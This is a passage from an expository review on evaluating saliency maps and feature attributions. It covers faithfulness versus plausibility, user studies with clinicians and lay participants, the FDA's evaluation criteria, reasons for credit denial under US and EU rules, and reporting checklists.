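Distinguishing between two uses of agreement resolves much of the dispute. Choosing the explanation method whose maps agree best with experts is a mistake, because it favors methods that hide a model's faults. Measuring agreement to learn about the model is reasonable once other tests have shown that the maps are faithful. Low agreement revealed that the network had learned colored squares instead of digits, but only because the gradient maps showed the squares. Jin and colleagues' objections are strong against the first use but mostly do not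 apply to the second.

### Confirmation bias and semantic match

Even when a saliency map is faithful to the model, the viewer still has to interpret it. In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) separate the evidence that a method extracts from a model, such as gradients, from the interpretation that a person gives it. They compare an interpretation to a scientific hypothesis, which has to be testable. For example, a heatmap over the liver is evidence, but it doesn't establish on its own the interpretation that the model has learned to recognize fatty liver.

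Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to dismiss or overlook evidence against it, makes such interpretations feel safer than they are. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a clinician who sees several maps that highlight fat in the liver. The clinician knows that fatty liver is a metabolic condition and assumes that the model has learned this too.

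Their remedy is to write the interpretation down as a rule and test it on many cases. They call the agreement between a human concept and the explanations a semantic match. For a model that classifies road scenes as safe or dangerous, the procedure is as follows:

1. State when the hypothesis applies, for example to every image with both a pedestrian and a zebra crossing.
2. State what the map should look like in those cases, for example that at least 80% of the attribution falls on the crossing.
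3. Calculate the validity, which is the share of the applicable cases in which the map looks as expected.
4. Choose a map that fits the hypothesis as a reference, and calculate the median distance of the other maps from it. A small distance means that the maps are coherent.
5. Check whether the distance from the reference separates the maps that fit the hypothesis from those that don't, measured by the AUC.

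The fourth step is necessary because validity depends on a sharp cutoff. Suppose we expect at least 60% of the attribution to fall on the diseased lung. On five films, one model's shares are 0.62, 0.64, 0.66, 0.68 and 0.30, and another's are 0.61, 0.75, 0.88, 0.99 and 0.05. Both models meet the expectation on four of the five films, so both have a validity of 0.8. But the second model's behavior varies much more from film to film. Its median distance from the second film's share is 0.14, compared with 0.02 for the first model.

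Cinà and colleagues tested the procedure on two language models that answer questions about a passage. They had trained one of them only on passages with the answer in the first sentence. On many passages, about half of that model's attribution fell on the first sentence, compared with about 10% for the other model, which was trained on answers from all over the passage. The procedure could therefore distinguish the biased model from the unbiased one.

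Another of their results is less secure. They trained a network to judge whether the red shape in a picture was big or small compared with the other shapes, and it was 91.5% accurate. Only the red, largest and smallest shapes determine the answer, but together these shapes tended to get less than half of the attribution. Cinà and colleagues take this as proof that the network relied on spurious correlations. It may have, but they summed absolute values over all the pixels, so the background's share could be large even in a correct map, as with planted features. Changing the background would test this more directly.

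Their AUC values are also less informative than they look. In the image experiments, the share of attribution on an object determines whether a map fits the hypothesis, and the distance between two maps is the difference in that share. A high AUC therefore follows largely from these definitions, so the validity and the median distance deserve more weight.

The procedure depends on faithful explanations, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge, and a rule based on a box tests only where the attribution falls. To test which feature in the highlighted region the model uses, an evaluator needs cases where the possible features appear separately. For the collapsed lung, these would be X-rays that show the condition without a chest drain, and X-rays that show a drain after the lung has recovered.

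### Whether people find shortcuts with maps

Experiments with people can show whether explanations improve decisions. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether someone who doesn't know about a shortcut can discover it from an explanation. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital's tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if none of the signals moved more than 10%.

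They then compared the maps using structural similarity (SSIM). The table gives results for hand X-rays that carry the hospital's tag, for which the ideal map highlights only the tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged films, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged films, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
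| Shortcut model and normal model on films without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the model did not. Someone who sees a bright tag therefore can't conclude much without a normal model for comparison. None of the methods reliably revealed that the model depended on the blurred background.

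The last row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only films without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give this user no warning. Guided backpropagation clearly gives none, because its maps are nearly the same for both models. The other three methods' maps do differ between the models, since their similarity is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. But this difference may not be a useful warning, because two normal models trained separately can also have different maps. Comparing two normal models would have shown how much difference to expect.

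They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some of them knew that the model might rely on spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, the experiment included TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept the user chose, and influence functions, which find the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives median ratings.

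| | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. People with SmoothGrad maps gave it a neutral 3, even when they knew what kind of fault to look for. In the similarity measurements, maps revealed a shortcut if it was visible and the user already suspected it, but real users with maps did not reject the model even under those conditions. Still, SmoothGrad users rated the shortcut model one point below the normal one, so the maps may have made them somewhat more cautious, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to be sure. With a warning but no explanation, people rated the shortcut model one point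 above the normal one, which is probably noise.

### Doctors with right and wrong advice

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant saw 80 films with a suggested finding, such as pneumonia, and decided whether it was present. The suggestion was right 70% of the time. It came with no explanation for 20 films, a Grad-CAM map for 20, a written explanation for 20, and both a map and a text for 20. Three radiologists had rated the clinical correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. An explanation can be clinically correct without being faithful to the model, so these ratings are closer to a measure of plausibility to experts.

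Accuracy across all the films did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated right advice from wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, people with only written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with only maps and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. The group with only written explanations was more inclined to agree with the model, whether it was right or not.

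The quality of the explanation mattered as Jin and colleagues' theorem suggests. A good explanation of right advice and a poor explanation of wrong advice both help a doctor decide correctly. When good explanations came with wrong advice, or poor explanations with right advice, maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. A map that highlights a real abnormality can lead a doctor to accept the wrong name for it. When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice, a map and text together did best, although the paper gives the gain over no explanation as 4.3% in one place and 6.3% in another.

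The participants' preferences poorly predicted what helped them. They liked written explanations best and ranked saliency maps slightly below no explanation. They also judged the model with saliency maps 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although both were equally accurate by design.

In a larger trial, saliency maps did not protect clinicians from a biased model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see the model's predictions with image-based explanations and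 231 to see the predictions alone. Each participant saw nine cases, and HealthDay (2023) reports that two of these had no AI prediction, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy.

When clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over a baseline with neither. The gain therefore can't be attributed to the explanations alone. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw the predictions of a systematically biased model, and according to the published summary, explanations did not mitigate the harm. The result for the biased model is more relevant to the case for plausibility, since one of its main arguments is that a strange map warns the user, and clinicians who saw the maps did no better. But each clinician saw only a few cases, and someone who audits hundreds of maps has a better chance of noticing a pattern.

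A smaller experiment did separate the effect of the map from the effect of the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% after they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The final 0.8-point increase was not statistically significant, and part of it could come from looking at the same scans again.

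### Predicting what the model will do

A diagnosis can improve for reasons unrelated to understanding the model. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested whether maps help people predict a model's output on new images, using 1,150 participants recruited online. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new images without maps. Some participants saw maps with the five images, some saw none, and a control group saw maps that highlight conspicuous parts of the image without using the model.

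Each of the three tasks used a different model. One told wolves from huskies largely by the background, such as snow. Another distinguished two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart. The third often confused two species of fox. The table gives the accuracy of people with maps divided by the accuracy of people without them, so a value above 1 means the maps helped.

| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
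|---|---|---|---|
| Control, ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for wolves and huskies. By the last session, people who had trained with it correctly predicted 84.1% of the model's outputs, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a saliency map shows which parts of an image the model uses but not which features of those parts. If the map highlights the ears of both species, people still don't know whether the shape, size or color of the ears decides the output. Maps were also less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked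 alike, which supports this explanation.

In the wolf experiment, ordinary people learned about a shortcut from maps under much more favorable conditions than those in Adebayo and colleagues' study, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Snow fills a large part of a picture, and the model was wrong on half of the images, so people could see cases where the background suggested one answer and the animal another. Someone auditing a medical classifier should likewise look at maps for incorrect predictions alongside maps for correct ones.

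Colin and colleagues also compared usefulness with faithfulness, as measured by the deletion test, and found a weak and, if anything, negative correlation. They call this alarming, but the finding comes from six methods and three tasks, and deletion scores depend on how the pixels are removed. The finding shows that a good deletion score doesn't guarantee a useful map, but not that unfaithful maps are as useful as faithful ones. On two of the three tasks, the control maps, which are unfaithful by design, lowered accuracy.

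Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, found a similar gap between measures and people. They randomly assigned 166 graduates in information technology to Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs of one class with their maps, estimated how often the classifier was right about that class, and judged which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

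| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgments about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of importance inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven measures that Kares and colleagues calculated, but people did best with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's lead over guided backpropagation in the judgments about single photographs was not significant. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the three groups, so asking people how they felt about the maps would not have identified the most useful one.

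Agreement between the map and the object's bounding box was one of the better predictors of success. In the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation groups, an increase of 0.1 in the share of importance inside the box was associated with an error 1.4 to 1.8 points smaller. This gives some support to plausibility, but the data cover only 12 classes. Classes with large, obvious objects may have both neater maps and an accuracy that is easier to guess.

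The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the three methods helped. The classifier, a ResNet-50, gets about three in four ImageNet photographs right. If the photographs were typical, someone who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time, which is less than the 37% error rate in the experiment.

### Experts and lay people

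Whether a saliency map seems plausible depends on who is looking at it. A lay person would probably expect a map for an enlarged heart to highlight only the heart, while a radiologist would also accept the edges of the chest. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper about language models that explain their own answers, argues that evaluators should consider people's expertise when collecting plausibility judgments. Experts can judge an explanation's quality within the task, and lay users can judge more general qualities. When a question has several valid explanations, the paper recommends accepting all of them instead of comparing every explanation with a single reference.

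The difference matters most when users know less than the people who checked the explanations. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, radiologists could tell which written explanations contained clinical errors. The participants, who were trained but not specialists, were more willing to agree with the model when it gave a poor written explanation than when it gave a poor map. An explanation that a radiologist would reject can therefore still persuade a junior doctor who has to act on it.

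Prior knowledge can also distort people's predictions about a model. People who know what a wolf looks like may predict that a model will recognize one, even if the model relies on the snow. Colin and colleagues kept this from inflating the scores by making half of the model's answers wrong. Their participants probably had few firm expectations about the leaves that could conflict with the maps, and every method helped at least slightly. The researchers caution that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for a machine learning expert.

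Results from one group of people may not apply to another. The review of medical imaging describes a careful experiment in which 118 people compared LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and counterfactual images, which are altered to get a different prediction. The counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, so they could judge whether an explanation was clear to them but not whether a doctor should accept it as a reason for a diagnosis.

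## Running and reporting a full evaluation

Separate test results can be combined into a verdict only if someone has decided which tests count, what order to run them in and what score is good enough. Two published cases, one on mammograms and one on refused loans, show how many of these decisions are left to the evaluator.

### Four criteria and 150 synthetic mammograms

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposes a way to evaluate explanations in medical devices that use AI. It is a research paper, not guidance that manufacturers have to follow. It applies four criteria in a fixed order: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. An explanation is consistent if it stays stable under small changes to the input. Fidelity is the paper's word for faithfulness. An explanation is useful if clinicians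 do their task better or faster with it than without it.

The researchers tried the first three on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Software had generated the images, so the exact position of every lesion was known. The model was an object detector trained on images of fatty breasts with lesions 7 mm in radius. It perfectly separated images with such lesions from images without them, so the researchers made the task harder by testing it on 5 mm lesions.

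The evaluation compared two relatives of Grad-CAM. Eigen CAM finds the main pattern in a layer's activations without using the model's output score. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network one at a time and gives more weight to those whose removal changes the prediction most.

| Criterion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Change the radiation dose or rotate the image | Similarity between maps fluctuated notably, while the detector's accuracy stayed stable |
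| Plausibility | Overlap between the map's brightest area and the lesion | Ablation CAM did significantly better |
| Fidelity | Randomize layers; remove the brightest area | Ablation CAM did better |
| Usefulness | Study with clinicians | Not tested |

The consistency result is hard to interpret. One example is a 50-degree rotation, far more than a patient would normally move. Accuracy was stable over the whole set, but the detector's score could still have changed on individual images, so some maps may have changed because the model's behavior did.

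To measure plausibility, Lago and colleagues drew a square around the brightest area of the map and calculated its intersection over union (IoU) with a square around the lesion. If the squares are the same size, moving one sideways by half its width lowers the IoU from 1 to one third. This measure is stricter than the pointing game, but like the pointing game, it ignores everything outside the brightest area.

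The strongest evidence on fidelity is that accuracy fell when the researchers removed the area Ablation CAM ranked highest, but not when they removed the area Eigen CAM ranked highest. One of their illustrations is less convincing. They present it as showing high fidelity because the map changed a great deal when they removed its brightest area, even though the detector's prediction stayed the same. In a deletion test, an unchanged prediction would count against the original map, since the detector evidently didn't need that area.

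Ablation CAM is therefore the better of the two methods for this detector, but there is no way to tell whether it passed, because Lago and colleagues set no thresholds and leave each application to define and justify its own. Their procedure requires a method to pass the consistency test before it is tested for plausibility, but that requirement has no effect without a threshold.

They also propose a scorecard to accompany an explanation method. One part describes the method, its intended users and task, its known limitations, and how it was validated. The other gives the results on the four criteria. The description matters as much as the numbers, because a map that is good enough for a developer looking for faults may be unsuitable for a radiologist making a diagnosis.

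### Why fidelity should come before plausibility

Lago and colleagues test plausibility before fidelity because an explanation that does not match a human perspective may offer little insight, however faithful it is to the model. They include only methods that meet the first three criteria in the usefulness study, so that medical experts don't spend time on poor explanations.

Testing fidelity first would save just as much time in that final study, because the same methods pass all three criteria in either order. The order does affect what the evaluator learns when a method fails.

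| Map | Plausibility first | Fidelity first |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | Goes on to clinicians | Goes on to clinicians |
| Plausible but unfaithful | Rejected for low fidelity | Rejected for low fidelity |
| Faithful but implausible | Rejected before anyone tests its fidelity | Kept as evidence of a possible fault in the model |
| Neither | Rejected for low plausibility | Rejected for low fidelity |

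Lago and colleagues describe a classifier that uses patient information in the background of the image, similar to the hospital's mark. An evaluator who followed their order of evaluation would discard a saliency map that exposed this and might keep the classifier.

Which test to run first to save work depends on whether radiologists have already outlined the lesions. If they have, it makes sense to start with overlap, which takes seconds to calculate, while fidelity tests may need thousands of runs of the model. If they haven't, testing fidelity first avoids asking them to draw outlines for a method that fails the fidelity tests.

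Haufe and colleagues put correctness even earlier. They would find out what users need, turn those needs into formal requirements, design a method, analyze it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. They would work on robustness and agreement with human knowledge only after that. A consistency check is still worth running at the start because it is quick.

The FDA researchers' order makes more sense for the narrower decision they consider, which is whether to show a map to clinicians. A map that clinicians find baffling probably shouldn't be shown to them, even if it is faithful. It should go back to the developers, who can test whether it has exposed a shortcut.

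### Reasons for refusing credit

US law requires a lender's explanation for refusing credit to be faithful, even if it isn't plausible. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the principal reasons. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

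Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing these reasons. The company later filed a patent application for it. The procedure works as follows:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile of an approved applicant.
3. Calculate the model's log-odds of default, $s$, for the applicant and for the reference.
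4. Divide the difference among the factors with Shapley values, using the reference profile as the baseline.
5. Name the factors with the largest contributions in the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues worked out which test of faithfulness this procedure implicitly applies. Suppose there are $m$ factors and a notice $N$ names $k$ of them. Replace a random group of factors $D$ with the reference values, and call the result $x^{\setminus D}$. For notices of a fixed length, the procedure chooses the one with the highest value of

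$$\text{Corr}_D\left(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\; \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right), \qquad P(D) \propto \frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}$$

A notice scores well if the log-odds fall further as more of its named factors are replaced. This is a claim about predicting changes in the score, one of the three families of claim. Two choices in the formula also need justification: the reference profile and how to divide effects that several factors produce together.

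An example shows why the reference matters. Suppose the log-odds rise by 0.05 for each percentage point of available credit in use and by 0.5 for each recent credit inquiry. The applicant uses 80% of the available credit and has six recent inquiries.

| Reference profile | Contribution of credit use | Contribution of inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the approval line: 60%, one inquiry | 1.0 | 2.5 |
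| Very strong applicant: 10%, no inquiries | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The main reason given for denial is inquiries with one reference and credit use with the other. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line, because the notice should show applicants where they fell short of qualifying. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its published example uses a more favorable profile, the 75th percentile of each input.

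The official interpretation supports their argument but doesn't settle it. One acceptable method compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, but another compares it with the average for all applicants. Both were designed for scorecards, which give each factor its own points and add them up. On a scorecard, a factor's Shapley value is the difference between the applicant's points and the reference's points. The procedure therefore gives the same reasons as an accepted method if the reference has the average points on each factor.

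That equivalence does not hold when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds by 4, but only together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
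| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Suppose the applicant's log-odds are 3.5 above the limit for approval and the credit use figure is wrong. Correcting that figure would be enough to get the loan, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Correcting either named factor alone would not be enough.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can fail for the same reason as occlusion. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors get a score of zero.

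| Choice | What the official interpretation says | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reasons must be factors the model scored, and no principal reason may be left out | Required |
| Number of reasons | No fixed number, but more than four is unlikely to help | Mostly settled |
| Reference profile | Averages near the passing score or for all applicants are acceptable | Near the approval line is well supported, but not required |
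| Joint effects | No rule | Open |
| How each factor counted | The notice need not say | Not required |

A lender can state its position on the open question before using the procedure, and then count how often the two rankings in the example would produce different notices for past applicants. The choice of ranking has little practical effect if the notices rarely differ, but if they often do, the lender needs a reason for its choice it could defend to a rejected applicant.

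### The rules at the end of 2026

Recent changes to US credit rules have left in place the duty to give accurate reasons. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2022 guidance that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that this did not change the law or the official interpretation. Another rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Its main changes concern unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programs, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). None of these changes removes the requirement to give notice of the reasons.

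From January 1, 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A full list of data would help the applicant in the example spot the error in their credit use figure, but it would not show which figures mattered most.

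The EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. In the passage that Haufe and colleagues quote, developers must make sure that organizations using such a system can "interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". The passage doesn't mention saliency maps or any measure of faithfulness. A hospital or bank could reasonably ask for evidence that its staff interpret the explanations correctly, since a map they misread won't help them use the output appropriately.

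These obligations do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved their start to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason for the delay was to have technical standards ready first.

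European data protection law gives individuals a right to an explanation. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post, describes how a mobile operator refused an Austrian woman a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. On February 27, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied", clear enough for her to understand which of her data had been used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. An American notice only has to name the factors, so one that meets the US rule could still fail the European one.

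### Setting thresholds before seeing the results

A threshold should reflect how much harm a wrong explanation would do. A developer who uses maps to search for shortcuts can accept many false alarms, because each takes a few minutes to check, so the maps may only need to do clearly better than chance. A lender that names the wrong principal reason in a notice has failed that applicant, even if its notices are accurate on average, so it needs a limit on the share of wrong notices.

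The threshold also has to allow for uncertainty. Suppose the peak of a map falls on the lesion in 60 of the 75 mammograms that contain one. The hit rate is 80%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 87%. If the threshold is 75%, the evaluator can't be confident that the method meets it. It is safer to require the lower end of the interval to exceed the threshold. About 250 images with lesions would narrow the interval to roughly five points either side of 80%.

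When two methods explain the same images, the evaluator should compare them image by image. Suppose one method hits the lesion in 60 images and the other in 52. If they disagree on only 12 images and the first method is right on 10 of those, its lead is unlikely to be chance, with a p-value of 0.04. If they disagree on 28 and the split is 18 to 10, the same eight-image lead has a p-value of 0.18.

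Testing more images does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the explanation method or from training. LIME and most Shapley programs use random samples, so the evaluator should run them several times and increase the number of samples until the result that matters, such as the list of reasons named in a credit notice, stops changing. Retraining the model from another random starting point shows whether the conclusions apply to the architecture or only to one set of weights.

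Choosing the measure after seeing the results makes a false pass much more likely. If an evaluator tries eight independent measures that each have a 5% chance of passing a useless map, at least one will pass it 34% of the time. Real measures overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but the evaluator can also vary the baseline value, the patch size and the threshold, which gives a useless map more chances to pass.

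Requiring a method to pass every test can reject good methods. A good method with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests passes all four only 66% of the time. The evaluator should therefore name one main measure for each criterion in advance, choose all settings on one set of images, and run the final test once on another. The report can include other measures if it states which ones the evaluator planned.

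### A checklist for the report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The checklist is not an agreed standard. They fill it in for a loan-default prediction model, which they explain with a version of SHAP that calculates exact Shapley values for decision trees.

| Item | What to report | Their credit example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and the score it explains | Decision trees; probability of default |
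| R2 | What counts as a feature, and how the map is displayed | 14 table columns |
| R3 | Baseline value or reference data | 1,000 samples from the training data |
| R4 | What it means for a feature to be absent | Values drawn without regard to the known ones |
| R5 | Path or sampling method | Exact calculation for trees |
| R6 | Mathematical guarantees | Seven, including completeness |
| R7 | Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | No sampling error |
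| R8 | Randomization tests | Similarity to the map of a random model below 0.1 |
| R9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| R10 | Known weaknesses that apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The example shows that a completed checklist can still leave questions unanswered. The infidelity of 0.012 is a larger error than it looks because it is an average squared error. Its square root is 0.11, so the attributions typically mispredict the change in the probability of default by about 11 percentage points. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the probability changed, which isn't given in the example. The example also lacks the stability measure called for in R9.

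The checklist covers the method in detail but has no item for the intended users, the expert reference or the pass threshold. The FDA researchers' scorecard covers users and plausibility, so the two work well together. An evaluator who combines them should add the written claim, the thresholds, the date they were set, and every planned test that failed.

### What to do after a failure

One response to a failure is to narrow the claim. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) describe a heatmap as a measurement rather than an explanation. They define an explanation as a plain-language hypothesis that predicts the model's output and that an experiment could refute. They tested one for a model that estimates the risk from colorectal cancer using small patches of tissue. The hypothesis was that aggressive tumor tissue and invasion of fat raise the risk score,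 while healthy-looking tissue and immune cells lower it.

The researchers moved a window across the tissue so that one feature at a time came into view, and recorded the logit. Including fat cells among tumor cells raised the logit from 6 to 11, as predicted, and this effect was consistent. But healthy glands often raised the logit too, and immune cells sometimes did. The results are consistent with the prediction about fat, but the predictions about glands and immune cells need revision. Moving the window also removes other tissue from view, so the test can't fully isolate the effect of fat.

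Schirris and colleagues then asked a language model, GPT-4o, to predict whether each of 132 patches would have a high or low risk score, using a description of the patch and the hypothesis. The AUC was 0.62, the same as with a much simpler hypothesis that mentioned only tumor cells and immune cells. The extra detail brought no measurable improvement, though GPT-4o's mistakes may have hidden a difference. Anyone who narrows a claim this way has to test the new version on fresh data, because the old data suggested it.

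The evaluator can also change the method, which makes sense when the fault lies in the formula or the settings. If two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same score and use the same kind of features. The evaluator should then compare the methods' baseline values and how they remove features, and measure each method's approximation error. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks needs a deeper explanation. Sometimes a direct experiment is better than any attribution. For example, a lender that wants to tell applicants which single correction would help most can run the model once for each correction.

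The third option is to replace the model with one that people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019. According to Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Rudin objects that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and give no direct access to how it works. A short scorecard needs no approximation, because adding up its points produces the decision.

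Oh replies that science often advances through simplified accounts, as long as researchers acknowledge their limits and test them. In Oh's main example, researchers trained networks to recognize type 2 diabetes in pancreas tissue. The explanations highlighted nerve structures, as well as cells other than the insulin-producing ones that diabetes research usually focuses on. They also suggested that hormone-producing cell clusters lie closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. The researchers measured the distances and confirmed this with a statistical analysis that accounted for age, sex and body mass index.

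This is a good defense of using explanations to find hypotheses, because the separate measurement would have exposed a misleading explanation. It doesn't apply to a credit notice, where the explanation goes to the applicant and nobody tests it afterwards. Oh limits the argument to scientific uses and acknowledges that it relies on one case study and gives no measurable standard for how good an approximation must be.

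Oh also argues that a readable model is itself a simplification of the world, so accepting one is much like accepting a simplified explanation of a complex model. But if a scorecard simplifies the world badly, its points still show exactly how it made its bad decisions. A post hoc explanation can be wrong about how a model made a decision, even if the decision was right.

Haufe and colleagues raise the stronger objection that simple models use suppressor variables too. A linear model might give age a weight only to correct blood pressure for its normal rise with age, and a doctor who read the weight could conclude that age affects the risk. They argue that no trained model, however simple, has a single clear interpretation unless we know how its training data arose.

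Their objection concerns conclusions about the world, while Rudin's concerns knowledge of the model. A readable model is therefore an excellent choice for a lender, which must report the factors it scored. It is less useful to a scientist looking for the causes of a disease, who would still face suppressor variables, though with fewer features to check. For images, a list of weights for individual pixels would be exact but almost useless, so readable models need larger parts, such as the separately scored patches of MedicalPatchNet. Before choosing a complex model, a team should train the best readable one it can and compare the two on new data. If their accuracy is about the same, the team can use the readable model and not have to prove that its explanations are faithful.
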